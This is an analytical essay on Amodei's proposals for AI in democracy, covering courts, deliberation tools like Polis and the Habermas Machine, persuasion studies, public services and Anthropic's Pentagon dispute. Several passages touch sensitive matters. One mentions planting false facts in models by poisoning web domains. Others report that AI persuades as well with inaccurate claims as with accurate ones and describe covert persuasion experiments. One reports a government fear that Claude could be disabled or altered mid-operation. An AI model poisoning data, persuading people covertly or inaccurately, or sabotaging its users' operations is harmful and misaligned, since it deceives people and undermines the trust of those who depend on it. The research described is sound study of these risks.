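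Brazil has gone further than the United States in using AI in its courts, and has clearer rules for it. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) write in *JudgeGPT* that Brazilian courts face the world's highest rate of litigation and have built their own AI systems. One system, in Rio de Janeiro, drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings. Since 2025, national rules have required human review of anything AI writes for a judgment. Judges may use AI to summarise documents or help with drafting, but may not ask it how to decide a case. Courts must list every AI tool in a national register and audit the riskiest ones.

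Amodei suggests something close to this, though in practice it may be hard to separate helping a judge from deciding the case, since even a judge who asks only for a draft gets one that favours one side.

The best evidence on how AI affects real courts comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges for every 100,000 people. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant built on Pakistani law, along with training in how to use it. The second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course.

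Districts with more of these trained judges resolved more cases. At the typical level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the judges had not become careless. But the experiment provides little evidence about impartiality. The researchers found little change in religious and gender bias in the wording of judgments, and they did not test whether similar people received similar outcomes.

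AI may decide disputes in private arbitration before it does so in public courts. The American Arbitration Association has developed a system that could decide cases much faster and more cheaply, starting with construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews the result. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes the work of Bridget McCormack, who leads the association and was previously chief justice of Michigan. At the state's supreme court, she reviewed complaints that lower courts had overlooked important evidence. She accepts that an AI would make mistakes too, but unlike many judges, it would have time to read every case.

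Two building companies can agree to such a system and accept its mistakes. The case for using it is weaker when consumers agree to arbitration in the small print of a contract, and criminal defendants cannot choose their court.

### Watching for violations of rights

Amodei also suggests, in a single sentence, that AI could monitor police and courts for violations of fundamental rights, "making constitutions more self-enforcing". At present, enforcing a constitutional right often depends on a victim who knows about the right, can prove what happened and can afford to sue. An AI could read every custody record and flag each case in which police held someone beyond the legal limit, even if no one complained.

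AI could also find patterns that no single complaint would reveal. In 2017, Stanford researchers led by Rob Voigt used computers to analyse body-camera transcripts from Oakland, California, and found that officers spoke less respectfully to Black drivers than to white ones, even after allowing for the seriousness of the offence and the result of the stop. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* suggests that an AI could similarly help courts by flagging a ruling that departs from the usual pattern, so that the judge reconsiders it before making it final.

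Monitoring works best for exact rules such as time limits. Judging whether a search was "unreasonable" is harder, and even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose that police make a million stops a year and 10,000 of them are unlawful. A monitor that catches 90% of the unlawful stops and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 49,500 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be right. No officer should lose a job because of an alarm alone, but human investigators would have 58,500 stops to review instead of a million.

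An alarm is also useless unless someone independent of the police has to act on it. A system that monitors every encounter between police and citizens also puts the citizens under surveillance.

### Judicial independence and the right to a human judge

Winter is optimistic that AI could reduce discrimination and improve transparency, but he is worried about the separation of powers. He imagines AI that matches human judges at everything relevant to judging, and a society that lets it decide most cases. Such a judiciary would have less democratic legitimacy, so the legislature would feel entitled to write more detailed laws and leave the courts less discretion. When voters disliked a ruling, they would blame the legislature for the law or for its choice of AI. Even politicians who valued independent courts would then face pressure to control them. The courts could end up too weak to protect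 minorities from the majority.

Winter admits this is uncertain, and it concerns AI fully replacing judges, which Amodei rejects. But a government could also gain influence over judges who only use AI for advice. A government that wants to change how a country's judges think normally has to appoint new ones over many years. If all the judges consulted the same model, the government might only have to change that model's instructions.

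*AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2024) shows how much instructions can affect an AI's legal decisions. The researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude to decide two major US Supreme Court cases, one on abortion (decided in 2022) and one on race in university admissions (decided in 2023). Without instructions about method, both models followed existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When the researchers told them to interpret the constitution by its original meaning, both overruled those precedents. The models also changed their answers whenever the researchers presented standard counterarguments.

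Coan and Surden conclude that AI shifts moral and political judgement in the law to the people who choose the model and word the question, rather than removing it. This undermines the hope that AI could read vague standards neutrally. It does less damage to the more modest hope that AI could apply a reading equally to everyone once a society has openly chosen it. Legislators or judges would have to make that choice in public, and who may authorise them to build it into an AI system is as much a question about self-government as about law.

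Outsiders might also interfere. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains and posting misleading material on them.

Keeping a human judge in charge helps only if the judge actually makes the decisions. If judges reviewed drafts from the model with 50 errors and caught one error in five, they would still sign 40 wrong decisions, all against the same group. Overworked judges may have little time to catch more. Judges can also add bias by overriding a machine selectively. Alex Albright's 2019 study of bail in Kentucky found that judges overrode a program's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

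Some people want a human judge even if the machine is more accurate. In *404 Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) argues that judging involves more than producing an opinion that sounds like a judge's. A federal appeals court took a similar view in February 2026, after a judge had told a newspaper how he used AI, and quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Posner said that even if a case were so close that deciding it was like tossing a coin, he would want a human to toss it, "so we can argue about it".

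A human judge can listen to a defendant, show mercy and answer for a decision, which are good reasons to keep human judges for serious criminal cases. These reasons are less persuasive for someone who has waited years for a court to settle a small debt, or who has lost a home because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Ferrari and colleagues report that India's lower courts have a backlog of 40 million cases. They also cite a study in which Americans rated the legitimacy of courts where AI took part in decisions. Black Americans rated these courts as more legitimate than white and Hispanic Americans did, perhaps because they had less reason to trust human judges.

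AI could help such people without deciding their cases. It could explain a summons in plain language, draft a defence or warn of a deadline, much as Amodei hopes it will help citizens claim benefits. This would make courts more impartial in a way he does not discuss, because a judge who hears a lawyer on one side and a confused person on the other is likely to favour the lawyer's client. But it would not shorten the wait for a judge, and might lengthen it if more people brought claims. Governments might then offer a quick decision by AI to anyone who could not wait. If only richer people could afford to wait, poorer people would have their cases decided by AI instead of a human judge.

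## Could AI inform citizens, help them agree and deliver public services?

Amodei's remaining proposals for democracies are about everyday public life. He suggests that AI could gather citizens' opinions and help them compromise, that better-informed citizens would strengthen democratic institutions, and that AI could help people get the services the state owes them. He covers the first two in a single three-sentence paragraph, where his only example is the Computational Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation that had worked with Anthropic.

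### How Polis finds agreement

The project maintains Polis, free software for large online discussions. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but they cannot reply to each other. In 2015, people in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how their government should regulate Uber.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, explain how the software finds common ground. It first uses a statistical method called principal components analysis to place every participant on a two-dimensional map, so that people who voted alike are close together. A second method, k-means clustering, divides the map into opinion groups. The software then gives each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

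score(*s*) = (share of group 1 that agrees with *s*) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × … and so on for every group

Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If 95% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 725 supporters but scores only 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If 70% of each group supports a second statement, it has 700 supporters and scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Polis ranks the second statement higher, although fewer people agree with it.

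This protects minorities, since a small group can block a proposal as easily as a large one. It also means the result is not a majority vote and depends heavily on how many groups the software finds. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 if there are two groups and 0.33 if there are five.

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has already written. It records how people voted but not why, so it cannot suggest a compromise that would address both sides' reasons.

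### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that does write compromises. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
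2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32, from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, judging by what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
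6. The system drafts revised statements that take account of the criticisms. The members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results.

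*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, a modest preference given that 50% would have meant a tie. The machine's speed is more impressive. It wrote in seconds what took human mediators several minutes, and no human mediator could read 10,000 opinions in an afternoon. But the experiments used small groups, so they don't show that the method works for a whole country.

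The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most. The machine succeeded mainly by predicting what people would accept. In the first round it weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the criticisms it tended to give minority opinions more weight than that. A designer can change this balance by changing how the system counts the predicted votes, but somebody has to decide what the balance should be.

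Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussions organised around it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the procedure a very controlled form of deliberation, because the participants never talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, says AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

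Some experimental evidence supports these critics. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak and argue in public. Neither changed their mind about the policy. Argyle et al. (2025) instead used AI to persuade people. Some people's opinions became more moderate, but the effects on how they treated political opponents were weaker and inconsistent.

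So AI can bring people's opinions closer together without making them more tolerant, and vice versa. Democracies arguably need tolerance more, because they can survive permanent disagreement about taxes but not about whether the winners of an election may govern. Amodei hopes AI will "drive consensus", but it might do more for democracy by helping opponents talk to each other.

Later work has looked for ways to involve more people. Tessler and colleagues say the democratic goals of wide participation, careful deliberation and equal influence are hard to combine. Their example is the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and others rewrote through public consultation. The new rules were widely praised, but the process took 20 years. AI could make such consultations much faster, though Tessler and colleagues say this still needs technical, empirical and theoretical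 advances.

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies participants' effort as a different bottleneck. An AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but each person still has to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would make participation almost effortless, but people might then no longer read and criticise a statement that takes other people's views into account, which is what changed participants' minds in the earlier experiments.

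### The public's constitution for Claude

In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to ask the public how its AI should behave. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. Its employees had written the list. At the time, a model compared two answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle, and training then steered Claude towards answers of that kind.

The company and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited 1,002 Americans to propose and vote on principles. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because people in earlier trials had been confused. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests they considered irrelevant or technically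 impossible.

Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues added statements in order of group-aware consensus, starting with the highest, until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in both groups. After they merged similar statements, the public's constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's (Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023)).

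About half the ideas were the same in both constitutions. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what AI should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitution. The one with the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, such as disability and physical appearance. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the exercise, describes this difference as clear but small. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics. When researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's principles explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

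The procedure worked well for questions Americans already agreed on, but it left out the ones that divided them. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted it to put individual liberty first. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so the public's constitution included neither. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left it to the model to handle trade-offs between the common good and individual liberty, which it still faces when answering some questions.

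Anthropic kept the final say, choosing the participants, the moderation rules, the cut-off and the final wording with its partner. It published these choices so that others could criticise them. The two models were experiments. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the models it released to the public in March 2024 gained one principle from the exercise, that Claude should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

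In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it calls the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) objects that the document's 79 pages never mention the public exercise. He adds that a 50% overlap also means a 50% difference, and argues that Anthropic showed public participation was possible and then ignored the result. "Ignored" is a little too strong, at least for the earlier models, given the disability principle, but one principle out of 75 is very little. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the new constitution seems to invite public review but leaves open whether reviewers would have any real power to amend it.

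Anthropic has since consulted far more people. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. These users did not vote on any rules, and critics of the industry describe such exercises as market research. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and suggested that other forms of participation might have to come from outside the technology industry.

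### Do chatbots leave citizens better informed?

People already ask chatbots about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations on its consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of conversations, and more often asked where candidates stood on an issue.

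The best evidence that such conversations teach people something comes from randomised trials with 2,858 people, reported in 2025 by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Talking to a chatbot about political issues made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, to about the same extent as searching the internet. This should reassure anyone who feared that chatbots would mostly misinform voters. But people could already search the internet, so the result falls far short of the more thoughtful citizenry Amodei imagines.

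AI might still help people who find political information hard to follow. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot built into a voting advice application, a tool that compares a user's opinions with the parties' positions. Users liked being able to ask about difficult terms. Their median answer was 5 on a 7-point scale when asked whether they understood the political landscape better. Daily chatbot users were more than twice as likely to report a higher gain as people who rarely or never used chatbots. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) similarly concludes that people's engagement and confidence with politics matter more than the chatbot's explanations. If so, the benefits may go mostly to people who already feel comfortable with chatbots or politics.

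The voting advice study relied on people's own judgment of how much they had learned, which research on persuasion gives strong reason to distrust.

### Why the ability to inform is also the ability to steer

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political instead.

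| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human.

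The AI seems to have won mostly by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier studies also found factual detail persuasive but disagreed about whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

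Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned just as much from them. How much they suspected the other side of making things up had almost no connection with how much it actually did. In experiments published in 2025, Hackenburg and others had already found that techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But accuracy varied widely between models in the 2026 experiments, and some were more accurate than the humans. So a persuasive AI can be accurate, but the people who build and instruct it have to make it so, because they cannot rely on its audience to notice inaccuracies.

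Even a perfectly accurate chatbot could steer its users. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a rent cap and ten against, all of them true. A chatbot that mentions eight from one side and two from the other tells no lies and leaves its user better informed, but it also moves the user towards one side. A test of factual knowledge would measure only what the user learned. Any answer short enough to read leaves something out, so a chatbot that informs people about politics always has some power to steer them. A better test would also measure whether users can state the best arguments against the position they end up with.

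This power has limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had practically disappeared. The participants had also volunteered for long conversations, which few voters would have with a campaign's chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), based on an experiment in the United States and Britain, describes penalties both for outreach that tries to persuade and for outreach that uses AI.

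Secret persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Perhaps the subject came up too rarely for the chatbot to make many claims. The result makes it less likely that a company could secretly change a country's political views through everyday chats, but a shift of 1 point could still decide a very close election if it carried over to votes.

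AI that openly tries to persuade voters already moves them more than campaign advertisements usually do. In American trials, a conversation of about six minutes shifted support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100 (PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*). Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and also found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, and xAI's Grok was the least.

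If every campaign had equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out, and voters might hear more facts from both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI would still have power, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. Amodei's hope for a better-informed public therefore depends heavily on the fairness of a few companies, including his own.

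### An assistant for dealing with the state

Amodei's proposal for public services is the most concrete of the three. He imagines an AI that would give people "everything you're legally entitled to by the government in a way you can understand" and help them follow confusing rules. His examples are health benefits, driving licences, taxes, social security and building codes. He writes that these services are open to everyone in principle but often work badly, and worse in some places than in others.

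Many people already use chatbots in this way. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that 89.5% of user requests in political conversations are for information, writing or document processing, a category that includes dealing with public institutions. It links this to research on "administrative burden", the time and paperwork that governments demand from people seeking a service.

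That burden keeps people from getting help. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania who were probably eligible for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those whom nobody contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those told by letter that they were probably eligible and 18% of those also offered help with the application by telephone. Practical help therefore raised enrollment more than information alone, and an AI could offer such help to everyone at little cost. But the people who enrolled because of the letters and calls were somewhat less needy than those who usually enrolled, so an AI assistant might not reach the people who need it most.

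Governments' own chatbots have had mixed results. In an early pilot of a chatbot for GOV.UK, the British government's website, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the government judged them not accurate enough for an official site. New York City was less cautious, and in 2024 journalists found that its chatbot for businesses was telling landlords they could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers and employers that they could take their workers' tips, both of which are illegal. Today's models are much better, and in January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with people looking for work. But a wrong answer from the state does more harm than one from a stranger, because citizens have good reason to rely on what the state tells them.

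AI has also helped the people who run services. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a team in Burkina Faso, working with the International Rescue Committee, that used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and that more than 6,000 women had come for care during pregnancy but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The team is investigating that gap. These examples come from Anthropic itself, and although they show that staff learned something useful, they don't yet show that patients did better.

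In 2020, Togo used machine learning to decide who received emergency cash, estimating poverty from satellite images and mobile phone records. Researchers found that this wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A full register of households would have worked better, but Togo didn't have one.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how automation can harm the people a service is meant to help. From 2016, software took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the earnings they had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months, then spent six months unemployed and on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The government sent unlawful demands for repayment to more than 400,000 people, who had to prove that they owed nothing. The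 software was crude, and a capable AI would have taken job changes into account. But it could also have found more genuine overpayments, and argued the government's case better than most claimants could argue theirs.

It therefore matters whom the assistant works for. An AI that knows the rules and a family's finances can find a benefit the family never claimed or a mistake on an old form. Amodei describes an assistant that works for the citizen, but the government would usually pay for it.

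Helping more people claim benefits would also cost money. Suppose 10 million people are entitled to £1,000 a year and 60% of them claim it. If an AI assistant raised that to 90%, the bill would rise from £6 billion to £9 billion. Legislators would have to find the money or narrow the entitlement. They would at least have to make that choice openly, whereas now complicated forms limit the cost by discouraging claims.

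### Do better services make people trust democracy?

Amodei says poor services are a major cause of cynicism about government. He adds in a footnote that when average people think of public institutions, they probably think of their experience with the tax authority or the office that issues driving licences. Satisfied users of public services do tend to trust government more, but this may be because people who already distrust the government judge the same service more harshly.

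Experiments suggest part of the effect is real. In Pakistan, Daron Acemoglu and three other economists told some rural residents, truthfully, that the state's courts had become faster. These residents became more willing to use the courts and trusted the state more in games played for real money. In Oregon, a 2008 lottery let some poor adults apply for public health insurance. Getting the insurance raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7%, but economists found no sign of an increase in later elections.

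Neither experiment measured support for democracy. People can trust a government because it runs good hospitals and still not care whether they can vote it out, and authoritarian governments can run good hospitals too. If AI made services equally good everywhere, it would remove one reason to prefer democracy as well as one reason to be cynical about it. Amodei's claim would be stronger if democracies delivered something their rivals could not copy, such as a right to appeal the assistant's decision to someone independent of the government.

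Good services may not be enough to create trust in government. In late 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, surveyed nearly 60,000 people in 30 countries. About two-thirds of recent users of administrative services were satisfied with them, but only 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government. Among those who felt they had a say in what the government did, 69% trusted it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. That gap was larger than the one between people who were satisfied with administrative services and those who were dissatisfied. These are correlations, though, and people whose party is in power may be more likely both to trust the government and to feel they have a say.

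## Who restrains democratic governments and AI companies?

All the benefits Amodei hopes AI will bring to people in democracies depend on their governments staying democratic. In 2024 he wanted these governments to have the most capable AI and the strongest armies, but he said little about what would stop them from using either against their own people. He wrote one sentence about monitoring police and courts, which doesn't address a government that controls the monitors. He took up the problem fifteen months later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in June 2026 he proposed laws to deal with it. By then his company was suing the American government in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

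### Four tools and who might use them

Amodei describes four uses of AI that he thinks tend to favour autocracy, although some also have legitimate uses in defence:

- Fully autonomous weapons: AI could fly and coordinate millions or even billions of armed drones, which could beat any army abroad and follow every citizen at home.
- Surveillance: AI could find a government's critics in a whole country's communications.
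- Propaganda: a personal AI could reshape its user's opinions over the years.
- Strategic advice: a "virtual Bismarck", named after the statesman who unified Germany, could plan how to combine the other three, and advise on diplomacy, research and the economy.

He then ranks the groups he fears might misuse these tools, judging them by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China has strong AI, an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies with leading AI come second. Undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, which their governments could seize, come third, and AI companies come fourth.

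Amodei ranks democracies high among the actors that might abuse AI, but he still wants to arm them with it because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

His ranking of the companies is harder to defend. He calls it "somewhat awkward" for a chief executive to raise the subject, and argues that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. But companies rank first on his own first test, access to AI. A government that seized a datacentre might get a copy of a leading model, but it would lack the researchers to build the next one. A company has both the model and the researchers. Some companies also have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom Amodei admits they could try to brainwash.

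### The safeguard that AI removes

Democracies have laws against turning the state's force on its own citizens. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the army for law enforcement, and the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. These laws work partly because a leader who wants to break them needs many people's help, and some will refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

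Suppose an illegal operation needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all of them go along is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only 10 people, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

A leader's need for other people's cooperation is an imperfect check on power. People don't decide independently whether to obey, since fear and obedience spread as easily as defiance, and thousands of officials have often carried out terrible orders together. But when a leader needs fewer people, there are fewer who can refuse. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

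Surveillance used to need a lot of people too. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of some 16 million. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Whether the law allowed this hardly mattered when nobody could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Americans may therefore have less legal protection than they think.

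### A rule for democracies

Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He calls mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda "bright red lines" that no democracy should cross. He finds the other two tools, autonomous weapons and strategic advice, harder to judge because a democracy may need them to defend itself, so he asks for extreme care and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

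The rule makes more sense if it covers only how a government treats its own citizens. Taken literally, it forbids too much, since a democracy that matches China's drones becomes more like China in at least one way. Even on the narrower reading, somebody has to apply the rule, and few governments will agree that their own surveillance programme resembles an autocracy's. Amodei seems to see this problem, because he wants new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He also wants an international taboo, and would treat some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity.

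### The laws he proposed in June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei turns the rule into proposals for American law. He suggests requiring autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, to respond to courts, legislation and senior human commanders rather than blindly follow orders. A court or legal panel could hold an off switch, developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority, or both.

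An off switch is the simpler of these ideas, but a judge may need hours to hear a case that drones could settle in minutes. The weakness of training is that if two politicians both claimed to have won a presidential election, the weapons would have to decide which one was the commander-in-chief, just when the country most needed people to decide.

He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, ideally for the police as well as the army. He accepts that democracies may need them against a foreign invader, but sees no justification for using them against Americans. The ban's effect would depend much on how it defined "fully autonomous". If one officer approves targets for a thousand drones, the weapons aren't fully autonomous, but one person still controls them all.

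His third proposal is to close a loophole that lets the government buy data Americans share with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk. The loophole is older than AI but matters more now that AI can infer so much from the data. This is the most practical of his proposals, because agencies can already do this and Congress could forbid it without settling any questions about future AI.

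The fourth would give any person or organisation facing action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. People wrongly accused of owing money under a scheme like Australia's Robodebt could then at least argue on equal terms. But they would still have less evidence than the government if it kept the records. Amodei doesn't say who would pay for this access.

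Amodei proposes regulating AI companies in a way similar to how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He says the law must limit this power to those four dangers and protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He had good reason to insist on these limits, because Anthropic was then fighting a government that had tried to cut it off from every federal agency.

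### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

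In the autumn of 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, which existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or stop a use the contract prohibited.

In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

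Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

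Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the company had grown more hostile in the press. He also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said that Anthropic had told officials at a December meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, it is the best evidence for the government's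 fear that Anthropic could veto operations.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). But Amodei had told the department before it acted that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

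The government's conduct also makes its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote they were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed with Amodei how they might work together on Mythos.

### What the courts have decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington could review one of the two designations. The courts reached opposite results:

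| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Risk covered by the law | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

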